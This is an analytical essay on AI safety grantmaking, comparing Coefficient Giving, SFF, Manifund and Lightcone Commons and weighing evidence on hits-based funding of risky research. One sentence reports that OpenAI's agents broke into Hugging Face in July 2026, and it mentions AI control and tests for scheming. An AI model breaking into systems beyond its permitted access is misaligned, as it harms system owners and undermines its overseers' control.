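| Political campaigns | Foundations cannot contribute to them |
| Most agent foundations research, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason | Open Philanthropy had judged it below its funding bar |
| Nuclear security | Less cost-effective on average than work on AI |
| Some technical safety nonprofits | Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers |

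Only the agent foundations row clearly concerns projects that might have been too speculative for Open Philanthropy, and Todd did not say why its staff had rejected them. He also thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss very small organisations, individuals and urgent requests because it was large and short of staff. His evidence is therefore stronger for a shortage of other funding than for Good Ventures disliking long shots.

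Open Philanthropy gave an even higher estimate in October 2025, the day after Berger announced that Good Ventures would reconsider some of the work it had ruled out. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimated that the grants the organisation could recommend to outside donors were typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It described some as outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures had chosen not to pursue, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

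But the estimate also covers benefits unrelated to taking more risk. Policy groups gain credibility when their donors fit the setting they work in, so a European group benefits from European money. Many grantees also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their income, so a dollar from another funder can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

This matching adds value only if the project is better than Good Ventures' marginal grants. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal dollar produces 1 unit of good, and an outside donor gives a dollar to a project that produces 1.5 units per dollar. If Good Ventures matches that dollar, the project produces 3 units. Good Ventures' dollar would have produced 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside donor has added 2 units, twice the marginal rate. The high end of the 2–5x range therefore requires projects much better than Good Ventures' marginal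 grants, even with full matching.

Open Philanthropy had an interest in making this case. Advising outside donors was part of its work, and it invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It did not publish its calculation or the list of grants it used. But it admitted that its own slowness on technical safety had left a gap, credited the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent fund set up in 2023, with filling part of it, and recommended other advisers. Todd, whose estimate was lower, was in a different position, though he too was trying to persuade people to donate. Their figures measure different things and depend on private judgements, but both imply that other donors had not closed the gap.

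### Was the alternative cautious too?

Habryka came to think that SFF was also risk-averse. In the 2026 conversation with Chen, he said its managers had too many opinions about which grants to allow. He said one new rule permanently barred anyone who did anything that remotely looked like advocating violence, even by telling a joke in which a fictional character did so. He expected the rule to discourage far more people than it was aimed at.

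His most concrete complaint was about speculation grants. SFF gives some people budgets for quick grants between rounds, and later judges how well they chose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* states that only applicants who receive one of these grants are guaranteed consideration in the main round, and that more than 95% of the applications recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. A full round takes six to eight months, so an organisation that needs money soon depends on the quick grants.

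According to Habryka, in 2026 SFF suddenly blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, including about 25 that had been told to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million. Chen, who had recently applied to SFF, was surprised by some details of how it worked but agreed that its application was the most complicated he had seen. He also praised the fund for attaching no restrictions to its grants and for making speculation grants fairly quickly.

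The managers do not appear to have replied in public, and Habryka was planning a rival platform. If his account is accurate, SFF had become more careful about advocacy, where a grant can cause legal or reputational trouble. But its 2025 support for MIRI and PIBBSS suggests that it was still willing to fund research likely to fail.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a more sympathetic critic who had been a recommender four times, thought the larger problem was too much work. His *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after the preliminary filter. Recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the whole round, an average of less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz often spent much longer, but still felt short of time and thought the process was breaking down. Rushing favours applicants whom the recommenders already know.

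Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, also uses the S-process, but its evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about. Applicants answer four questions. Mowshowitz, who had agreed to be an evaluator, expected a first round of about $20 million, with recommendations by about 23 October 2026. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the initial donors, so some of Moskovitz's money may reach projects through evaluators who do not work for Coefficient Giving.

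### How much of the gap remained

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expanded after FTX's collapse. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* rose from about $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, including Lightspeed Grants. They fell to $24 million in 2024, the year Good Ventures announced its exits, and rose again to $35 million in 2025.

This was a lot of money relative to the exits alone. Good Ventures had said the exits made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, or under $30 million across all causes by Habryka's estimate of its giving. But SFF already had its own grantees to support, and the higher bar of 2023 had affected far more of Open Philanthropy's spending than the exits did.

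Much of the other money in the field now goes through advisers. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on grants, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds work on AI welfare. The outside digest that counted Coefficient Giving's public grants also estimates the size of other AI safety donors. Some money appears twice in its figures because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
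|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 226 | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | – | $350m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 89 | $30m |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | 234 | $6m |

SFF and Manifund, which can fund a project because one person is enthusiastic about it, gave about a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving in 2025. Even with Lightcone Commons included, they are likely to give only about 6% as much in 2026. The digest puts the Long-Term Future Fund's giving at only about $3 million, though the fund has not reported its grants for a long time.

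Longview's grants could change this conclusion, but outsiders know little about them. Habryka believes that Longview has to choose grants that look credible and legible to its donors, and that this rules out most of the value. In reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, a Longview grantmaker agreed that there was little public evidence of Longview's usefulness and offered to share more with people considering donations above $100,000. Outsiders can't test Habryka's claim without a public list of Longview's grants.

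The well-known organisations that lost access to Good Ventures funding mostly found some support elsewhere. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone; $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank; $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; and $244,000 for a network of agent foundations researchers. These sums may not have been enough to meet the organisations' needs.

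In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also calculated how its recommenders would have allocated another $15 million. They would have given an additional $1.21 million to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, $950,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio, and $840,000 to the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but only $160,000 more to MIRI. Much of the extra money would therefore have gone to established groups rather than eccentric projects that no other funder would support.

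Other funders left some kinds of work short of money. Todd had reported a $1 million shortfall at Non-trivial, which runs programmes for school students. Non-trivial does not appear among SFF's published recommendations for 2025, and would have received $90,000 of the extra $15 million. If Habryka is right, advocacy groups that needed fast funding also lost their main source of it for a time in 2026.

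The clearest gap was in funding for individuals and very new projects that needed tens of thousands of dollars and had no organisation behind them. Open Philanthropy was likely to overlook them, SFF's application was too demanding, the Long-Term Future Fund had run short of money, and Manifund's regrantors had only $2 million a year between them. Most of the grants would have been small, but someone had to find and judge each project individually.

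## Are the larger and faster grants since 2025 a return to hits-based giving?

The funders most willing to back small, unproven projects had little money, so how much risk the field takes still depends mainly on Coefficient Giving. Since early 2025 it has investigated grants more quickly, required fewer people to approve them, and made several far larger than before. The new procedures restore some of the discretion Karnofsky wanted program officers to have in 2016. The largest grants are weaker evidence of a return to hits-based giving, because they went to people whose merits an outsider can easily see.

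### Fewer approvals and shorter checks

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had sped up its grantmaking by shortening investigations, dropping steps that caused delay and moving decisions closer to the grantmakers who knew most about each case. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, whereas in 2016 every grant needed sign-off from both Karnofsky and Tuna. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

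Removing a required approval helps unusual proposals most. Suppose each senior reviewer judges independently and has a 90% chance of liking a conventional proposal and a 30% chance of liking an unusual one.

- Two approvals needed: the conventional proposal passes 81% of the time, the odd one 9%
- One approval needed: the conventional proposal passes 90% of the time, the odd one 30%

The odd proposal becomes more than three times as likely to be funded, while the conventional one gains little. The same increase applies to odd proposals that are bad or harmful, so the one remaining reviewer has to be good at spotting them.

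Another of the changes may favour safer projects. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, published in March 2026, Berger wrote that staying nimble partly meant shorter investigations and approvals for "lower-risk grants". The 50/40/10 rule of 2017 did nearly the opposite, because its shortest process was for the tenth of an officer's grantmaking that senior staff did not have to agree with. Berger did not define "lower-risk". If it means unlikely to fail, the shorter process gives busy staff another reason to choose safe projects, but if it means unlikely to do harm, harmless projects with little chance of success also qualify.

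He did write that as the organisation grew and worked with more donors, there would be a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" to become more risk-averse, and that he wanted it to keep making occasional bets that seem weird. Money from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. Some of those donors may be newer to the field than Moskovitz and Tuna, and may want grants they can quickly understand.

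Staff now also try to create organisations that they think should exist. According to Berger, many of the best grants had required someone to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. A hits-based funder should like this work, because it produces opportunities that no other donor has seen. But it can mean choosing the idea before the person, which reverses Toner's earlier preference for finding an impressive person first and worrying less about the idea. A grantmaker who identifies a gap and then recruits someone to fill it is relying on their own view of the field. Berger recognised this risk and warned against treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

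### Where the largest grants went

Coefficient Giving highlighted four AI safety grants in its September account.

| Recipient | Amount | Terms | Why an outsider might approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution (new) | $160m | $108m committed, $52m conditional | Its leader was chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute (new) | $10m | Initial grant | Its founder won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics |
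| Redwood Research (existing grantee) | Over $70m | Two years | It pioneered well-known lines of safety research |
| Epoch AI (existing grantee) | $68m | Three years | It publishes data on AI progress that anyone can inspect |

Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is the boldest of the four. It announced its $160 million grant in July 2026, about a month after its founding, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The grant is 320 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2016, although Resolution, like MIRI, does theoretical work that few people are qualified to judge.

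The founders' careers make this grant much easier to defend than MIRI's. Irving had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and his co-founder Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. The research could still fail completely. Resolution is betting that AI systems can now do much of the theoretical work, and plans to have 40–80 staff within two years of launch. It hopes either to give people better reason to be confident that advanced AI is aligned or to find out why that is hard, so even a negative result might be useful.

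The last $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the team needs. Coefficient Giving could therefore keep about a third of the money if Resolution grew more slowly than planned, but the announced conditions do not require the research to work. This fits Karnofsky's advice to trust strong leaders, though he preferred to attach few or no conditions.

Tsimerman's grant is the clearest example of the new speed, as Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. In 2016, one program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research before a grant one-twentieth the size. The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute aims to develop methods for quantifying AI risks, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that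 the institute hopes to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30–100 that September. Tsimerman's Fields Medal is excellent evidence of his mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that he can run a large institute or that more mathematicians will make AI safer.

Redwood Research and Epoch AI already had long records. Redwood works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the incident. Epoch's new three-year grant is more than double the total it received over the previous four years, so its annual support will rise to at least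 2.7 times the earlier average.

Renewals like these are consistent with hits-based giving. Venture capital funds also put more money into companies that are doing well, and Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started when it was unproven. But a large renewal mostly follows up an old bet. Berger's example of an early bet is the training programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. Cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger picked this case because it went well, and he disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

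None of the four grants highlighted in September looks like that one, but they are a small and flattering sample. They total about $308 million, some of it for later years, while Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The rest could include dozens of little-known student projects.

### Why a large grant can be a safe one

The size of these grants is not a good measure of boldness, because the amount at stake is a poor guide to how widely the results could vary.

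The table adds one large grant to a known group to the invented portfolios from earlier, with $10 million for each funder.

| How the money is spent | Expected good | Standard deviation | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten $1m grants to known groups, each with a 90% chance of producing 1 unit | 9 | 0.95 | Almost zero |
| One $10m grant to a known group, with a 90% chance of producing 10 units | 9 | 3 | 10% |
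| Ten $1m grants to unknown people, each with a 10% chance of producing 10 units | 10 | 9.5 | 35% |
| One $10m grant for a single untested idea, with a 10% chance of producing 100 units | 10 | 30 | 90% |

The single large grant to a known group has less than a third of the spread of the ten small grants to unknown people. Judging boldness by size would therefore wrongly rank the large grant as bolder.

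Redwood and Epoch are probably closer to the second row. Both will almost certainly produce competent research, but nobody knows how much danger it will avert. Resolution is closer to the last row, because so much money depends on one leadership team and a related set of ideas. It is less extreme than the invented example because it plans to pursue several research areas and to pass a small part of the money to outside researchers, which would help if its own ideas fail.

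Resolution's grant may therefore have widened the range of possible results for Coefficient Giving's whole portfolio while being easy to justify. A funder could reasonably concentrate its money this way if it thought the team was exceptional, but this strategy differs from searching widely for unknown people, and the loss would be much larger if the team disappointed.

### Why the funder is in a hurry

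Coefficient Giving's main reason for making larger and faster grants is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, earlier than many experts used to expect. If it does, taking a year to approve a grant would use up much of the time in which the grant could help. Claire Zabel set up a team in 2025 to plan for this possibility, while the organisation's other AI teams continue to prepare for a range of dates.

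Short timelines make some long shots more urgent, but they also favour people who can start immediately. MATS took several years to grow from five fellows into a major training programme. If transformative AI were three years away, a funder would have less reason to support an unknown student who might be running a good organisation in seven years. The funder might prefer Redwood for that reason, even if it were no more afraid of failure.

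The organisation is also preparing for new donors. Employees and early backers of Anthropic and OpenAI stood to become very rich if the companies went public. Smith reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told him that spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving roughly $40 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient Giving. But organisations need time to hire and plan, so he and his colleagues want them to start growing before the money arrives.

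Staff time is the scarcest resource. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), a former grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That is roughly $17–33 million each. Someone who made only grants of $257,000, the median size in Open Philanthropy's earlier AI safety grantmaking, would have to make 65 to 130 a year to direct that much, while one or two grants of $20 million would move about the same amount.

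A grantmaker may therefore choose large projects even when they know that small ones do more good per dollar. Suppose a new project needs $1 million, takes 100 hours to investigate and produces 5 units of good, while a familiar organisation needs $20 million, takes 50 hours to investigate and produces 20 units.

- New project: 5 units per $1 million, and 0.05 units per hour of staff time
- Familiar organisation: 1 unit per $1 million, and 0.4 units per hour of staff time

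The new project is five times better for a funder that is short of money, but the familiar organisation is eight times better for one that is short of staff.

The calculation leaves out what the new project might become. Berger argued in March that creating new grantees can bring greater benefits later, and he was willing to let AI giving grow slowly in 2026 if staff needed the time to create them. Coefficient Giving is also trying to relieve the shortage. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises fellowships for junior grantmakers, who would help lead investigations and look for organisations worth founding.

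### Project Tailwind

Of the changes since 2025, Project Tailwind has the most potential to bring in people Coefficient Giving doesn't already know. Coefficient Giving launched it in September 2026 as its first open call for founders. It is recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organisations, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. Applicants can propose their own ideas or choose from a list.

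Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

- **Pre-seed:** $200,000–$2 million to develop an idea, build a team and test the approach over 9–18 months
- **Seed:** $2–20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18–36 months
- **Scale:** $20 million to $200 million or more, for a "world-class founding team" or an organisation with a strong record

The pre-seed grants come closest to the 2016 approach. Individuals can apply without having set up an organisation, and the funder can learn from a small grant before making a larger one. A founder whose idea works can ask for more money after three months. Coefficient Giving expects projects that receive the largest grants to have "a meaningful likelihood of success", whereas Karnofsky had been open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

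Applicants for every size of grant submit a track record, and the strongest go straight to a short pitch meeting. Fast review could again help people with famous employers, because a reviewer can recognise their merits in minutes. Coefficient Giving also says it does not expect to answer everyone. The smallest grant is $200,000, so the programme does little for someone who needs $20,000 to try an idea for a few months. Other funders were also failing to reach such people.

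Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced any awards from the call yet, so Tailwind is only evidence of what the organisation wants to do. Tailwind's first list of grantees will be more informative.

### Objections to the new pace

Public criticism is mostly about what happens when a lot of money reaches a small field quickly, and few people have criticised the speed itself. Leicht, in *The Flood*, fears that newly rich employees of AI companies will find only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of them with similar tactics. If their donations are too concentrated and visible, he argues, they will provoke opponents and could damage the whole cause. He recommends building a wider range of groups first. He is writing about political spending by new donors, but the worry applies to any funder that finds it quicker to expand organisations it already knows.

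Rapid growth could also leave grantees exposed to a fall in AI share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on investors' valuations of those companies. Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the concern applies mainly to the expected new donors. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes also depend heavily on AI.

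Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One thought the chance was at least 10%. If that happened, many donors could cut back at once, just after Epoch had roughly tripled its capacity and Resolution had hired dozens of people. Another commenter thought this might matter less, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI progress had stalled. Chen noted that Anthropic has since gone public, which makes at least part of the new money more likely to arrive.

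### What would show a real return

A rising share of first-time grantees would be useful evidence only if analysts counted grants as well as dollars. About 55% of the roughly $308 million in the four highlighted grants went to new organisations, but nearly all of that was for Resolution, whose founders were well known. A better count would separate new organisations led by prominent people from those led by people without prizes, senior posts or famous employers. An analyst could start with Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants sorted by funder and recipient, but would have to find the founders' backgrounds elsewhere.

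Published failure rates would help if Coefficient Giving defined failure before making the grants. Tailwind is a good opportunity to do this. Suppose it made 20 pre-seed grants to projects that were each forecast to have a 10% chance of earning further support. About two should earn it. If 15 did, either the projects were much safer than forecast or the standard for renewal was low. Coefficient Giving could publish its forecasts and later decisions as totals to avoid embarrassing individual founders.

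It could also report how often staff fund a project that a senior colleague doubts. Requiring only one reviewer's approval might lead to more such grants or almost none, depending on whether investigators submit only proposals they are sure will pass. If the new system gives grantmakers more freedom, they should now be funding some proposals that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2023 or 2024 because colleagues disagreed about them.

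## Does funding riskier projects produce more large successes?

Making it easier to approve proposals that a senior colleague doubts is worthwhile only if such proposals sometimes succeed on a large scale. Karnofsky's argument relied on two empirical claims, that a few projects produce most of the value and that legible criteria such as credentials and track record fail to identify those projects in advance. He cited a 2012 essay in which Paul Graham had made similar claims about startups, writing that a few big winners produce nearly all the returns and that the best ideas look bad at first.

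### Why the first claim is not enough

The first claim is a reason to avoid legible grants only if the second is also true. Suppose 100 legible projects and 100 obscure ones all cost the same. Ten of the 200 will each produce 100 units of good, and the rest will produce nothing.

| Where the ten successes are | Average good per legible project | Average good per obscure project |
|---|---|---|
| Eight legible, two obscure | 8 | 2 |
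| Five legible, five obscure | 5 | 5 |
| Two legible, eight obscure | 2 | 8 |

In every row, 5% of the projects produce all the value. But a hits-based funder should choose legible projects in the first row, ignore legibility in the second, and choose obscure projects only in the third.

The answer can depend on what other donors would fund. If they would pay for three-quarters of the legible projects anyway, and a new donor cannot tell which, the new donor's average legible grant in the first row adds only 2 units, the same as an obscure one. A funder may therefore have good reason to look for obscure projects even when credentials predict success, because other donors already use credentials to choose projects.

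### Freedom to fail

AI safety has no agreed measure of success, so the best evidence comes from medical research, where citations are a rough measure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, typically appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

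The institute did tolerate early failure. It ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements predicted renewal only at the second. Scientists who weren't renewed received two more years of funding while they looked for other money.

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. Because the scientists were not assigned to the two groups at random, the researchers gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the Hughes scientists in previous funding, high-impact papers and several other respects. They then compared how each group's output changed.

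By the study's preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and it nearly doubled the number in the top 1%. These gains took four or five years to appear. But the Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

An increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. If the institute had only picked the most talented people, it should have seen more hits and fewer flops. The estimates also imply that a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% rose by about 40% (1.96 ÷ 1.39). However, the Hughes scientists had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar, so the study cannot show how many extra hits a donor with a fixed budget would get. Azoulay and colleagues also could not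 rule out that the selection committee was good at recognising people who were about to take their research in new directions anyway.

The results provide little evidence about backing unknown applicants. Universities nominated the candidates, and the institute looked for people who had already published an important paper without their mentor. It chose people with visible track records and then gave them freedom to fail. Coefficient Giving did something similar with Resolution, whose founders had excellent credentials and an uncertain research plan. The study is good evidence for Karnofsky's advice to trust strong leaders and attach few conditions, but it does not test his practice of funding people whose merits are hard to see.

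The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme comes closer to testing that. Since 2019 it has invited speculative proposals and told applicants in advance that failure is acceptable. The fund first screens proposals for plausibility with applicants' names hidden. An international jury then decides which ones deserve money, and a partial lottery settles the final choice. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre describes an evaluation that her consultancy, Technopolis, carried out with the fund. Applicants' past citations influenced the awards less than in the fund's conventional scheme, and unusual combinations of ideas influenced them more. Citations to the resulting work also varied significantly more from project to project. About a quarter of the grantees said they had missed their original objectives.

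A hits-based funder would expect a wider spread, but Vingre gives no figure for how many projects became exceptional successes. The 1000 Ideas grants, at €50,000–175,000 for up to two years, are also much smaller and shorter than the conventional ones. A project that produces only one or two papers tends to have more erratic citation results than one that produces ten, even if both take the same scientific risks.

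### Can reviewers recognise a hit in advance?

The second claim, that legible criteria miss the best projects, has weaker support. Panels of expert reviewers score each NIH grant application. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer follow-on patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The panels were therefore at least as good at predicting hits as at predicting ordinary output. The association held even among applicants with similar publication records, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals that was not on the CVs.

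The scores were much less useful for close decisions. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored in the best 20%. NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

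The two analyses are compatible. Reviewers can reject weak applications and pick out a very small group at the top, but they can hardly rank the good applications in between. Neither analysis shows whether panels turn away future hits, because both cover only grants that NIH funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the few funded applications with worse scores were not typical of applications with such scores.

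NIH staff occasionally funded an application that the panel had ranked in the bottom half. In the original analysis, these cases made up about 1% of grants and did better than their scores predicted. This is modest evidence for Karnofsky's view that a well-informed officer should sometimes overrule the consensus, though this approach depends on staff using the power rarely and choosing well.

Reviewers may also be too hard on the most novel ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to review. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. The team measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords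 that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower on a 10-point scale than the least novel, after adjusting for the applicants' publication records and several features of the proposals. They could make this comparison for only 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, and at the low end a little more novelty raised scores, so a moderately novel proposal would have lost few points.

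Reviewers also gave lower scores to work close to their own field. This complicates Karnofsky's advice to let the person who knows a subject best decide, since that person may also see the most faults in a proposal. But the specialists seemed better at telling the strongest proposals apart, so their harsher scoring may have been useful.

The reviewers' 2.7-point penalty could reflect a prejudice against new ideas or a fair estimate of their prospects. The team never learned which ideas would have worked, and it could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

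Grant panels may not pay much attention to the proposed idea. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment in a Dutch competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the full proposal had no detectable effect on the rankings. Either the summary contained enough information, or the panellists were mostly ranking CVs.

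### One enthusiast or a lottery

If panels cannot rank good proposals reliably, a funder could reject the weak ones and choose among the rest in some other way. Averaging reviewers' scores is a particular problem for a hits-based funder because, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments*, a simple average works against novel ideas, which seldom get consistently high ratings.

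Denmark's Villum Foundation gives each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme a "golden ticket", which funds one application whatever the other reviewers think. Manifund's regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders have similar power. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* announces research into the Danish programme's effects but reports no results. The case for letting one person approve a grant therefore depends mostly on the theoretical argument about averages.

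Lotteries allow a better test, because chance makes the winners and losers comparable. According to HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford, a study of a lottery for exploratory research grants in New Zealand followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. It could not establish whether winning affected their later output. With so few people, it had almost no chance of detecting a difference in rare, very large successes. If 2% of winners and 1% of losers had a major success, a trial would need several thousand researchers to detect the difference reliably. The British Academy is running a larger trial of partial lotteries. Its early results cover the range of applicants and the burden on reviewers, but do not yet show whether lotteries lead to better research.

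### How far the venture capital comparison goes

Startup investing is a clear example of the first claim. Graham wrote in 2012 that two companies, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for about three-quarters of the total value of the hundreds of companies his firm, Y Combinator, had funded. This was a paper valuation at one unusually successful investor, so it can't be taken as typical of the industry. Azoulay and colleagues also cite Tian and Wang, who found that startups whose investors were more tolerant of failure were later more innovative.

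Philanthropy lacks several features that make this strategy work for investors, including a limit on losses. A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested in a company, but a $1 million grant that speeds up a dangerous technology or discredits a field can do far more than $1 million of damage. Donors can therefore safely copy investors' tolerance for failure only when the worst likely outcome is that the project achieves nothing.

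An investor can make money on a company that everyone else wanted to fund, because the investor still owns the shares. A donor who funds a promising project that others were ready to fund adds very little, because the project would have gone ahead anyway. A list of famous grantees is therefore much weaker evidence of good judgement for a donor than a list of famous companies is for an investor.

Donors also have no price with which to measure the value of a success. Manifund has tried to construct one from the later fundraising of projects that its regrantors backed early.

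### The Timaeus grant

In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that applied singular learning theory to AI safety. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund calculates that if its grant had bought shares in Timaeus, their value would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost by then. Manifund suggests that this may have been the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure.

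The calculation depends on the price one large funder was willing to pay. Coefficient Giving has committed only $108 million of the $160 million, and the rest is conditional. If the notional stake shrinks in proportion, it is worth about $5.1 million, slightly less than the programme's budget. More importantly, Resolution has yet to do most of the research being funded. If that research fails, the grant to Timaeus will still count as having returned 53 times its cost by Manifund's measure.

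Timaeus looked risky in 2023 because it was a new organisation with no record of its own, and few people could judge its mathematics. But four regrantors supported it, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. An outsider could have taken their support as a good sign, but only after the regrantors had given it.

It is harder to say whether someone else would have paid. The Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious alternative, was short of money that summer, but Lightspeed Grants was also funding new projects in 2023, often with similar amounts. If another funder would have provided the same money three months later, Manifund saved Timaeus three months. Manifund's contribution was much larger if Timaeus would otherwise have broken up. Manifund does not estimate how likely either outcome was.

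The same accounting works less well for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 in late 2023, and Manifund estimates a roughly tenfold return. But Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it would very probably have existed without Manifund. Manifund calls this grant less exciting for that reason, but it doesn't deduct what others would have paid when it calculates returns.

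There is a stronger case that some of its smaller grants made a difference. In July 2023 two regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which had never received outside funding and was then building a game. It later switched to making tools for examining the inside of AI models, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic have used them. A funder that considered only the merits of the original plan might not have made the grant.

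### Successes that Coefficient Giving claims

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving published a list of what it considered philanthropic wins in AI safety. The entries differ a lot in how risky they looked and how much they depended on the funder.

MATS is the clearest example of an early bet on something obscure, since it began as a student side project. It might still have started on a smaller scale without that bet, because the Long-Term Future Fund already existed and might have made a smaller grant. The main evidence that MATS succeeded is the high share of its alumni who work in AI safety. But many of them presumably applied because they already wanted such a career, and some would have entered the field without MATS.

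Cybench, a test of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, looked much safer. It was led by Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, whose team was very likely to produce a working benchmark, though it was uncertain whether anyone would use it. Coefficient Giving says it has become a key part of pre-release checks on models. Other funding was available for this kind of work, including the AI companies' own $10 million safety fund. Cybench suggests that a grant to someone with excellent credentials can also produce a success, which counts against the claim that legible criteria always miss the best projects.

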